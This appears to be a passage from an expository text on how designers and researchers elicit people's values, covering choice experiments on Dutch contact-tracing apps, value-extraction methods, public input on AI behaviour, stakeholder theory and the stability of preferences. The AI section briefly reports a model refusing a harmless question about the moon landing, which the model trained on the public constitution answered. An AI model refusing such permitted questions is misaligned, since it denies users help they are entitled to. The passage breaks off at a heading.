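Neither a ranking nor a threshold shows how much of one thing people would give up for another. A discrete choice experiment measures this by asking people to choose repeatedly between versions of a product that differ in several features at once. Researchers have used such choices to study vaccination and cancer screening and, in the Moral Machine experiment, whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They usually assume that each version has a utility for a person, meaning a number for how attractive it is:

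U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x describes a feature, and each β is the weight that the person gives it. The last term, ε, covers everything the researchers did not measure. If V is the measured part of the utility, the model gives the probability that a person will choose version A over version B as

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Two equally attractive versions each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. The researchers then look for the weights that best fit people's choices.

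In April 2020, the Dutch government was planning an app that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. In *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020) asked 900 people to choose 14 times between two imaginary apps and no app. One choice appeared twice, and 84 per cent of respondents gave the same answer both times. The table shows some of the average weights.

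| Feature | Compared with | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| €5 a month for users | No payment | 0.85 |
| €10 a month for users | No payment | 1.29 |
| Users may meet in groups of up to 10 | Groups of up to 3 | 0.56 |
| Users may meet in groups of up to 100 | Groups of up to 3 | 0.04 |
| Everyone who receives a warning gets a test | Only people with symptoms | 0.40 |
| Health authorities learn of a warning if the user consents | Only the user learns of it | 0.28 |
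| Health authorities learn of a warning automatically | Only the user learns of it | 0.01 |

The weights for asking for consent and for informing the authorities automatically differ by 0.27 (0.28 − 0.01). Five euros are worth 0.85, or 0.17 per euro. Consent is therefore worth about €1.60 a month to the average respondent (0.27 / 0.17). If two apps differed only in this respect, the formula predicts that an average respondent would choose the one that asks for consent about 57 per cent of the time.

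A designer who reads only the average weight may conclude that people do not care about a feature when they in fact disagree strongly about it. Jonker and colleagues used a version of the model that also estimates how much weights vary between people. For groups of up to 100, the average weight was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 2.50. If the weights follow a bell curve, as such models commonly assume, about a third of respondents felt nearly twice as strongly about groups of this size as the average respondent felt about €10 a month, some for and some against.

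The averages also leave out 226 people, a quarter of the sample, who refused every app they saw. Jonker and colleagues could not tell whether these people would have accepted a better app, so they excluded them and counted them as people who would never use one. Half of the respondents aged 75 or over were in this group, compared with 9 per cent of those under 35.

Jonker and colleagues' choice of features limited what they could find. They told respondents that the app would meet legal standards for privacy and security, because the government had promised this. The experiment therefore could not measure how much privacy mattered, although half of the respondents said they worried about the app's security. Another Dutch experiment on the same subject varied other features, including the number of deaths the app would prevent, the number of people it would wrongly send into quarantine, and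 whether shops could turn away customers who had not installed it. Its main finding is in its title, *Societal Effects Are a Major Factor for the Uptake*. Jonker and colleagues did not include these effects, and money mattered most in their experiment.

### Predicted and actual use of the Dutch app

Jonker and colleagues also predicted how many people would use the app. The most realistic version would reach 64.1 per cent of the population, slightly above the government's target of 60 per cent. Even the least attractive version would reach 59.3 per cent.

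The government launched the app, CoronaMelder, in October 2020. *The epidemiological impact of digital and manual contact tracing* estimates downloads and active use nationwide. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* (Ritsema, Bosdriesz and colleagues, 2022) analyses what 29,766 people in the Amsterdam region told contact tracers after testing positive.

| Measure | Share |
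|---|---|
| Predicted use of the most realistic app | 64.1% |
| Respondents in the same survey who agreed that they would use an app | 43.1% |
| People who had downloaded CoronaMelder by the end of May 2021 | Almost 30% |
| People who were still using it then | About 18% |
| Amsterdam cases who reported using it, October 2020 to February 2021 | 16.2% |

The prediction was far too high. Asking people directly whether they would use an app gave a closer estimate than the model, though it was still far off. Even among those who had chosen an app in all 14 tasks, only two-thirds agreed that they would use one. Picking the better of two apps on a screen takes no effort and involves no commitment. Jonker and colleagues had warned that people might be less willing to use an app once the crisis seemed to be over, and that members of an internet panel probably like apps more than most people do.

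The experiment's forecast of who would use the app was also partly wrong. It put the highest use among people under 35. In Amsterdam, use rose with age until about 58 and then fell sharply, so only the low figure for the oldest people matched the forecast. Of people born in the Netherlands, 20.2 per cent used the app, compared with 8.0 per cent of those born in non-Western countries. The researchers had not balanced their sample by country of birth.

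Despite this case, choice experiments can predict behaviour well. Jonker and colleagues cite studies of flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening in which they correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of individual choices. The weights may also be sound even when the forecast is wrong, since people can prefer an app that asks for consent to one that doesn't and still install neither. A design team can reasonably use the weights to choose between versions of a product, but it should not assume that people will use the version that scores best.

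### Drawing the list from people's own words

Researchers need a list of values before they can survey people about them. Liscio and colleagues developed Axies, named after the Greek word for values, a method for drawing that list from what people have written about a subject. They used two Dutch consultations in which citizens chose between policies within the government's constraints and could explain their choices. The consultation on lifting COVID-19 restrictions produced 59,461 usable explanations, and the one on energy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân produced 3,221.

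Nobody could read all of these, so software decides which ones the annotators see. It represents each opinion as a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then picks the opinion that differs most from everything so far:

next opinion = the one whose distance to the nearest opinion already shown, or value already recorded, is greatest

One participant wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again because "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". After showing an annotator this opinion, the software would skip similar remarks about lonely grandparents and pick a different one, such as a worry about the economy. For each opinion, the annotator considers which value lies behind it, then adds the value's name and keywords to a personal list or changes an existing entry. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their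 lists.

Three annotators then combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they decide whether to merge them, reword them or leave them as they are. Finally, they write down what it means to hold each value. In the test, reading took each person a little over an hour and combining the lists took each group about two hours.

The Axies lists were much more concrete than Schwartz's ten values. The COVID-19 lists included mental health, economic security and belonging to a group, and the energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and local benefit. When members of the public used the lists to label 100 opinions on each subject, they found more values with the Axies lists than with Schwartz's and agreed with each other more often, although agreement was low for all the lists. Some of the value names were unclear to outsiders, especially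 "distrust", which stood for the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf.

Two groups worked on each subject separately, so comparing their lists helps show how much a list depends on who makes it. Liscio and colleagues compared the lists by checking which opinions people had labelled with each value. They concluded that the lists were consistent because every value in one list overlapped with at least one in the other. This test is weak because one shared opinion is enough for an overlap. For COVID-19, one group listed "acceptance of misbehavior" and the other had no value with a similar name. All six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35, so groups with less in common might have differed more.

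### Public input on how AI systems behave

AI companies have used votes and rankings to ask the public how their models should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an early exercise in 2023. It built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written set of principles (a constitution). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write one.

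The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add any. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything the training could not affect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. Many AI agents can now send emails, so a similar exercise today would have to let people vote on that statement.

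Huang and colleagues kept the statements with the broadest support and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the public's statements and the other written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

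The model with the public constitution showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories of a test for stereotypes, and did equally well in language and mathematics. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. For example, it explained why scientists believe the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. However, it declined to give an opinion on political questions more often. The models were otherwise trained identically, so the constitutions probably caused these differences. But as *C3AI* (2025) pointed out, nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows each principle.

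Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, objected that people in this exercise had voted on comments, not values. The comments included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and two people who support the same comment may have different things in mind. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use in making a choice that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, and look for one quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

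In one study, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what participants paid attention to when they made similar choices themselves, and summarised their answers on "values cards". The cards distinguish ideas that people might describe with the same word. "Honesty", for instance, might lead to one card about admitting how weak the evidence is, another about preventing misunderstandings, and a third about speaking from the heart.

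Participants then compared cards and judged which value was wiser in a given situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one, perhaps because it captures what mattered about the other or balances it against something else. The judgements form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to a wiser one. In the trial, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, so the trial cannot show whether such a model would give better answers.

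OpenAI followed with pilot studies of around 1,000 people and then a larger report, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. Another AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

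The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's training rather than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. One researcher inferred that people would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review that also considered risks participants had not been asked about, such as mass political persuasion. It did not check the final wording with the participants. The exercise changed the written Spec, but the report did not compare models trained before and after the change.

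OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in more public feedback of this kind. Other researchers have asked smaller groups to decide what the questions should be. For *CALMA* (2025), groups at MIT and in India worked out their own dimensions for judging a language model's answers. They distinguished values, which determine the dimensions, from preferences, which determine where on a dimension an answer should fall. Participants also debated whether "factuality" and "citations" were one dimension or two, a decision researchers normally make for them. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) reports that people who examined an AI research assistant named values specific to research, such as scientific integrity and replicability, as well as general ones such as sustainability and respect. A national vote on how chatbots should behave would probably not produce "replicability",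 although it matters a great deal to scientists who use chatbots.

### Can a majority overlook a wronged minority?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a majority or an average can conceal serious harm to a few people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises it against Collective Constitutional AI, describing the process as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had anticipated this. They did not select statements by total votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed:

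group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose that one group has 700 members and the other 300.

| Statement | Group of 700 agrees | Group of 300 agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 60% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first statement would narrowly win an ordinary vote. The actual constitution included only statements with a score of at least 0.723, so only the second would get in.

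The formula answers the objection for people whose votes place them in a group of their own, but it does little for a minority spread across both groups. If blind people made up 2 per cent of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, as high as any statement scored in the actual exercise. The formula also cannot add a principle that a minority needs if most people reject it. In this case most people were sympathetic, and the public constitution included a principle, missing from Anthropic's, about accessibility for people with disabilities. A minority that the public dislikes could not count on the same result.

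Klingefjord and colleagues reject both averages and cross-group agreement because they yield only what the paper calls "the fat middle of wisdom". In their trial, the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top of the graph without anyone having chosen those people as experts. This is an advantage over counting votes, but it depends on other participants recognising that those values are wiser. It would also help to know who made up the roughly 11 per cent who did not call the graph fair. If they were mostly from one religious or ethnic group, the high average would be much less reassuring.

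Value dams protect a minority more directly, because a small number of strong objections is enough to stop a feature. But they can also work against another minority. If 12 per cent of couriers strongly objected to an Arabic version of the app because they disliked working with immigrants, the value dam would block it. The company should build it anyway, but it would have to ask the couriers for their reasons, as well as count their objections, to know that.

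## Whose values are collected

Designers have to decide whose values to collect, and each of the three methods tends to leave out different people. Conceptual analysis misses any group that doesn't occur to the analyst. Document review favours people who publish and people whom researchers have chosen to study. Interviews and surveys reach those who turn up and are willing to talk. A delivery company, for example, can survey its couriers because it has a list of them, but it has no list of the pedestrians they almost hit or the restaurant staff who wait for them.

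### Almost everyone is a stakeholder

Researchers identified bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders of an app that tells passengers when their bus will arrive. Such an app may also affect the drivers' managers, taxi firms and anyone who shares the road with a driver trying to make up time. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) concede in *The Watcher and the Watched* that potentially everyone, including future generations, is an indirect stakeholder of a technology, so they concentrate on the people it affects most.

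In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues ask teams to justify each group they include and say that the reasons for leaving a group out can be equally important. This is good advice, but it doesn't cover how to compare a slight annoyance to a million people with a serious injury to ten, so researchers have to use their own judgement. Ajmani and colleagues observe that researchers' reasons for calling some stakeholders "key" often go unexamined.

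### A prison owner and an alien legislator

Ajmani and colleagues' complaint that the usual definition admits the owners of for-profit prisons comes from a thought experiment about software that predicts whether a convicted person will offend again. Judges use its predictions in sentencing. The argument has four steps:

1. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the software or whom it affects.
2. Designers should value the perspective of all stakeholders, and only of stakeholders.
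3. The software affects the prison owner, who earns more if it overestimates the risk and judges send more people to prison.
4. Therefore, designers should value the prison owner's perspective.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it absurd has to reject one of them. Ajmani and colleagues revise the first premise, but the second looks weaker, because "valuing" a perspective can mean either finding out what it is or letting it influence the design. Designers have a good reason to find out that the owner profits from overestimates, since he might lobby for them, but no reason to help him. The experiment does show that being affected by a technology isn't enough to earn someone influence over it, though people often use the word "stakeholder" as if it were.

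Another thought experiment is meant to show that the definition is also too narrow. The people of Earth have legitimately elected an alien to make policy for them. It lives light years away, will never use the software, cannot be harmed by anything on Earth and doesn't care what happens here. The alien is therefore not a stakeholder under the definition, but Ajmani and colleagues think designers should consider its view. They chose an alien because one could argue that the software affects an ordinary legislator, who depends on voters and might one day stand trial.

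This thought experiment is less convincing. We might listen to the alien because it has the authority to decide, just as a designer listens to a lawyer because the lawyer knows the law, even if neither has a stake in the software.

To solve both problems, Ajmani and colleagues borrow a definition from management research, in which a legitimate stakeholder is someone to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, because the system owes him only the basic duties it owes everyone. The alien is supposed to qualify because people elected it, but an election gives a legislator duties to the voters, and it is unclear why it would give the system duties to the legislator. The definition could also exclude the wrong people. If duties owed to everyone don't count, a stranger filmed while crossing a square may have no claim to be heard, because the system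 owes everyone the same privacy.

Ajmani and colleagues also propose adding a moral premise that designers must prioritise people whom society systematically marginalises. They take this premise from critical race theory, which studies how institutions sustain racial inequality. Designers would then rank a previously convicted person from a racial minority above the prison owner. This works better because designers openly state the moral judgement behind the ranking, so others can dispute it.

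### Women's views in the privacy literature

Research can include a group without reporting whether its views differ from those of others. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues searched 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 for findings on privacy and gender. Thirty-two reported empirical findings about privacy, but none analysed whether men and women differed. Women presumably took part in many of these studies, yet a designer who read all 32 papers would not have learned whether women worry more than men about cameras in public places.

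### The watchers and the watched

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues mounted a camera on a roof to film a university plaza. They covered the window of an office below with a 50-inch screen that showed the video live, with almost the same view as the window. They then studied what the people on the plaza thought of the setup.

For the survey, research staff recruited 750 people at a card table in the plaza. The questionnaire explained that a screen in a nearby office was showing the plaza live and that faces were recognisable. It asked for people's reactions before it mentioned privacy. Of the respondents, 53 per cent were surprised and 22 per cent thought the screen violated their privacy. Among those who saw a violation, 36 per cent said the screen would still violate their privacy even with a large sign about the camera.

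Respondents also judged seven places where the video might appear. Twenty-four per cent objected to a windowed office in the same building, and 28 per cent to a windowless one. Forty-seven per cent objected to an apartment half a mile away, and 43 per cent to millions of homes around the world. Forty-five per cent accepted all seven places, 16 per cent rejected all seven, and the rest accepted some and rejected others. Women objected more often than men in every case.

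The researchers also interviewed 120 people for about 20 minutes each, in four groups of 30 with equal numbers of men and women. One group was on the plaza, and another sat in the office with the screen. The other two sat in the same office, one with the real window and one with a closed curtain, and had to imagine the screen. The table shows what share of the first two groups called each arrangement "not all right".

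| Arrangement | Men watching | Women watching | Men on the plaza | Women on the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video in someone's office, as installed | 0% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
| Live video in an apartment half a mile away | 0% | 53% | 21% | 47% |
| Live video in millions of homes worldwide | 0% | 47% | 40% | 50% |
| Recording the video | 53% | 79% | 60% | 93% |

Men watching the screen objected to almost nothing except recording. Men on the plaza were significantly more concerned about where the video might appear. Women's answers to those questions did not differ significantly between the two positions. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and remain concerned about this even when they are watching. However, the table's first row shows a large gap between women watching and women on the plaza. With about 15 women in each group,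 the gap may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to conclude that position made no difference.

If the researchers had interviewed only men in the office, they would have concluded that hardly anyone minded live video. The original plan concerned health, mood and creativity, and the people on the plaza raised values it had left out. In the interviews, people who objected cited informed consent more often than privacy (38 per cent against 29 per cent). Some people felt that the video lacked the fairness of a real window, where someone being watched can look back.

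The answers also showed that a larger audience can draw fewer privacy objections, contrary to what a designer might assume. Among survey respondents with mixed views, 80 per cent objected to showing the video in a single apartment nearby, but 66 per cent objected to showing it in thousands of homes in the same city. One interviewee found a viewer in Tokyo less creepy than one down the road because the distant viewer couldn't come to the plaza. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues add that a larger audience might include someone who could help in an emergency. A design that took these views seriously would keep the video in the building, tell people about the camera and record nothing. The researchers themselves recommend including both men and women among the users, the indirect stakeholders and the design team.

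This study's results also depended on who took part. More than half of the survey respondents and 90 per cent of the interviewees were between 18 and 25. People in a hurry and people who avoided the plaza had less chance of being included. The watchers were volunteers recruited through flyers and the card table, so they may not represent people who work in a windowless office for years. Such workers might value the view more, or come to feel uneasy about watching strangers all day.

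### People who cannot answer

Some people affected by a technology cannot answer a survey about it, such as a two-year-old with a talking toy bear, a nursing home resident with advanced dementia, or people who have not been born yet.

A team can ask a proxy, someone who answers as they believe the person would. The best proxy knows the person well and has no interest in the outcome, but few people meet both conditions. With the fall detector, a resident's daughter may know better than anyone how he feels about being watched, but she would also worry less if the camera were on. The team can usefully ask her what he has done as well as what he would want. If he always locked the bathroom door when he lived alone, that is better evidence than her opinion that he wouldn't mind. The team can also watch the resident himself. If he keeps covering the sensor with a towel, he may well be objecting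 to it, even if he can't say why.

An advocate, such as a patients' organisation, argues for people's interests without claiming to know what each person would say. Advocates are often more independent than relatives, but they know the group better than the individual and may have their own policies to defend. A team designing for dementia patients would benefit from hearing both relatives and advocates, particularly when they disagree.

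Designers can't consult future people or anyone who knows them, so they have to reason on their behalf. They can safely assume that people in 2090 will need clean water, but not that those people will share our views on privacy. Friedman and colleagues describe "multi-lifespan design", an approach to problems that one generation is unlikely to solve, such as recovery from genocide or the regrowth of ancient forests. It calls for technology that later generations can adapt, so designers don't have to guess what those generations will want, though an archive is easier to make adaptable than buried radioactive waste.

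Designers could also have a language model answer a questionnaire in the voice of almost anyone, but the model may need background information to answer accurately. In De Ninno and colleagues' role-playing study, the model predicted players' answers no better than chance until it had background from the game. It was therefore useful as a stand-in for people whom researchers had already observed closely, who need a stand-in least. For someone with advanced dementia, a model would have to rely largely on what other people have written, and so would repeat the omissions of document review.

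Ajmani and colleagues warn that researchers cannot learn what stakeholders think by speculating about it, and having a model speculate for them doesn't solve the problem. The plaza study shows how far imagination can mislead. Among the men who only imagined having the screen, 40 to 47 per cent objected to showing the video in the nearby apartment, while none of the men who were looking at the screen did. Designers can still use a model to suggest concerns if they then ask people who might have them.

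### Who convenes, pays and interprets

Even people who take part have little control over what happens to their answers. The convener chooses the questions, the analyst decides what people meant, and the sponsor usually decides whether to act on the results. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself which proposals from its public consultation to adopt.

A team may also consult the right people but ask only about the technology, when technology alone cannot solve their problem. At the software company that built an internal knowledge base, some employees worried about their reputations. Anonymous posting could help, but managers also had to decide whether and how annual performance reviews would reward contributions. Friedman and colleagues use this case to argue that teams should design such policies together with the technology. If the designers had dealt only with the software, they could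 have learned exactly what employees needed without having the power to provide it.

Researchers also have a less visible kind of power when they interpret what people say. In the plaza study, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that some remarks fitted more than one category, and that their theoretical commitments and research questions helped them choose between categories. Some people said that anyone who disliked being filmed could avoid the plaza. The researchers called this "implied consent" but filed it under "nonissue", apart from informed consent. As a result, informed consent appears in their figures only as a reason to object to the video. They explain why they classified the remarks this way, so readers can disagree.

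Alan Borning, who helped to develop value sensitive design, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that this kind of openness was too rare. They wanted publications to give more room to the participants' voices and to make the researchers' voices clearer. They also thought value sensitive design should tone down its claims about universal values and explain the context in which a list of values arose. If a paper reports that "users value autonomy", readers need to know whether the users said so, the researchers inferred it or the word came from a list.

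The plaza study, for example, ends with the researchers' belief that the need for some privacy in public places is rooted in human biology, and that neither individuals nor societies can function well without it. They may be right, but the belief goes well beyond what 750 questionnaires could show. Readers who know about this belief can look more closely at how the researchers chose their questions and categories. A general statement of a researcher's background is less useful because it doesn't show which decisions that background affected. Listing the groups the team left out and the remarks its coders disagreed about would be more informative.

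### Consultation after the decision

Another objection is that participation can lend legitimacy to a decision already made. For example, a developer could ask residents about the fence and the access road, then claim to have consulted the community about the power station. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (Verma, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) includes "decide-announce-defend" among the practices that lead people to oppose energy projects. It describes how officials chose the site of Shippingport, an early American nuclear power station that opened in 1957, largely for its geography and through a bidding competition among utility companies, without consulting the community. Early nuclear designers widely used the same top-down approach, which led to strong public opposition and, in some places, moratoria.

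Verma and colleagues want developers of fusion, which releases energy by joining atomic nuclei, to involve the public while the design can still change. When people oppose a project, Verma and colleagues look for differences between developers and communities over values, the norms derived from those values or the design itself, rather than assuming that opponents simply lack information. They propose replacing one-off consultations with several kinds of engagement over many years. Their own projects include focus groups, design workshops and a virtual-reality model of a fusion plant.

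Starting early partly answers the objection, because people can influence how much waste a plant produces only before the design is settled. But Verma and colleagues also hope that participation will help fusion to spread. Organisers who share that hope may find it hard to accept that a community doesn't want a plant at all. Before the first meeting, organisers could publish a list of decisions still open and say what response would make them abandon the site. Residents could then judge whether the meeting was worth attending.

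Verma and colleagues also find that developers are seldom asked to state their own values in public engagement on fusion, and that the environment is represented only indirectly. A community may therefore explain its values to a developer without learning the developer's own.

### Weighing one group against another

Even after fair and early consultation, someone has to decide how much each group's answers count. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a proposed fusion plant and 99,000 live elsewhere in the region, and that 20 per cent of the neighbours and 80 per cent of the others would accept storing radioactive waste on the site.

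| Weight of the neighbours' answers | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1%, their share of the population | 79% |
| 50%, equal to the rest of the region | 50% |
| 75%, because they bear most of the risk | 35% |

The same answers can support or defeat the proposal, depending on how they are weighted. Giving every answer equal weight treats everyone as equally affected, which is wrong here. Giving the neighbours three-quarters of the weight recognises their risk, but the figure is arbitrary and gives less weight to people elsewhere, who might have to live with a dirtier power station if the proposal is rejected.

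Verma and colleagues describe how hard it is to select and weight a community's values fairly and transparently. A growing number of researchers recommend the best-worst method, in which experts name the most and least important values and compare the others with those two. The resulting weights are clear, but they reflect the experts' judgments. The list of values sometimes comes from published research, so the community may not have contributed to the list or the weights. Some researchers worry that the method could overlook or misrepresent what individual users value.

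Experts can reasonably judge how far a leak would spread, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much a neighbour's fear of one should count. Before anyone knows the results, the team could ask both groups which weighting they consider fair. It could also publish the outcome under several weightings, so that the neighbours can see whether the proposal passed only because of the weight given to their answers.

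## Whether people's answers reveal values they already hold

Anyone who weights the neighbours' answers assumes that those answers reflect something the neighbours value. The word "elicitation" also suggests that the values already exist and a researcher only has to draw them out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff questioned this assumption in his 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* It opens with two survey questions, one of which asks people to remember the last time they tired easily and say what they would have paid to avoid it that one time. A respondent can name a sum, but she probably had none in mind before the interviewer asked. Fischhoff observed that researchers in fields such as survey research and economics make very different assumptions about what values people already hold, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into the answers.

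### Discovery, construction and practice

On the discovery view, people already hold well-defined values that careful questions can uncover. *Knowing What You Want* describes this as an article of faith among those who study values and choices. They treat a questionnaire as a neutral instrument, like a thermometer. If they are right, rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, and two good methods should rank the same options in the same order. On this view, differing results mean that researchers need better questions.

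On the construction view, people hold a few basic values and work out the rest when asked. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, 2006) argues that people cannot know what they want in every situation, so they infer it from their basic values and whatever cues they find. A courier may be sure that she wants to be safe but never have considered whether customers should see her on a map. Her answer could depend on whether the interviewer has just mentioned stalkers or lost parcels. This view predicts that answers will be steadier on familiar matters than on unfamiliar ones, and it implies that researchers should help people think. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) compares survey designers to architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than to archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

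On the practice view, values take shape in what people do. Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, warn of an "entity trap", in which researchers treat privacy and autonomy as things already present in a document or in somebody's head because the words are nouns. Boenink and Kudina regard these words as shorthand for the results of many past judgements, and think the words acquire a definite meaning only in a particular situation. For example, a doctor who respects patients' autonomy still has to work out what that requires when a patient comes in with a minor complaint for the third week running.

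*Values as Hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, and treats a value as a hypothesis that designers confirm by acting on it. It argues against the common advice to understand values first and apply them to a design afterwards. If values take shape in practice, their meaning should shift once people use a product, and people's habits should reveal values that they never mentioned. Designers would then learn most from prototypes and long observation.

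Each view may be right about some values. A mother can already be convinced that strangers should not talk to her child at night, but have no opinion on whether a toy should remember last week's conversation.

### Asking the same people again

Repeating a question is the easiest way to test the discovery view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in such things as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

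The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer. It was 99 per cent or higher for three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent for three that divided the participants. Someone who chose by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent, so the answers were far from arbitrary. Still, only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

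People took longer when they departed from their usual answer on the divisive comparisons, in one case 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This fits the construction view but does not refute the discovery view, because a person with settled values can also hesitate between two nearly equal claims and decide differently on different days.

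Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80 per cent of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73 per cent of the time, so individual values look barely distinct on this measure. However, much of the apparent inconsistency comes from the method. When the researchers ran the same analysis on imaginary participants who always applied one fixed rule, the models agreed only 89 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify even a perfectly consistent rule.

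Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Some relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A designer would want to rely on a participant's later answer if she had decided on reflection that a patient's past drinking should not count, but not if she had overlooked the drinking because she was tired.

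Researchers cannot always tell from a record of choices whether people simplified their rule because they had thought it through or because they were bored. The 404 were also the more persistent participants. About a thousand others dropped out early or failed attention checks, and their answers may have been less stable. A design team can borrow the method with little effort by repeating a few questions a week later and asking those who changed their answers why.

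### Changing the question

Different methods can also produce opposite rankings. Gregory and colleagues report experiments in which people compared an improvement in consumer goods, such as a better camera, with an improvement in air quality. The consumer goods ranked higher when people said how much they would pay for each, but cleaner air ranked higher when they chose between the two. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) ask in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the method.

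Gregory and colleagues describe an older experiment that suggests which part of people's answers is reliable. Two groups judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society by saying how many times greater or smaller it was than a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other.

| Death caused by alcohol | Standard of $1,000,000 | Standard of $10,000 |
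|---|---|---|
| Average multiplier | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Implied cost to society | $910,000 | $8,900 |

The two groups' multipliers were almost the same, although the second group's would have been about 100 times as large as the first's if people had already had a dollar figure in mind. The groups also rated the causes very similarly relative to each other, with a correlation of 0.94. Gregory and colleagues take this to mean that people had reliable views about which deaths were worse but had not stored them as sums of money. The participants may instead have ignored the standard and used the multipliers as an ordinary rating scale, but the dollar figures would mean nothing in that case either.

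Walasek and Brown (2023) suggest a more general reason for such results. They argue that people have no single psychological scale on which they value everything they choose between. If they are right, a person can hold two values firmly and still have no settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other, so she has to invent an answer when a survey question requires it. This should make designers cautious about the €1.60 a month that consent seemed to be worth in the Dutch experiment on contact-tracing apps. The finding that people preferred an app that asked for consent is probably more reliable than that figure.

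Figures that people make up when asked are not necessarily random. Gregory and colleagues cite studies in which different ways of pricing environmental goods agreed to within about 50 per cent. They still recommend dividing a complicated good into parts that people can judge separately, because people asked for one overall figure tend to overlook some considerations.

*Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* reports on two forums in which the organisers built formal models of what members of the West German public valued in energy policy. The models conflicted substantially with the participants' intuitive judgements, and the participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. Satterfield (2001) found that stories and images helped people express a wider range of environmental values, including many that had nothing to do with cost.

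Help of this kind can turn into persuasion. Fischhoff points out that advertisers and politicians study the same cues to get people to convince themselves. A team could guard against this by having one group's facilitator begin with a product's benefits and another group's begin with its harms. If both groups reach similar conclusions after discussion, the starting point probably did not produce them.

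### When people say one thing and do another

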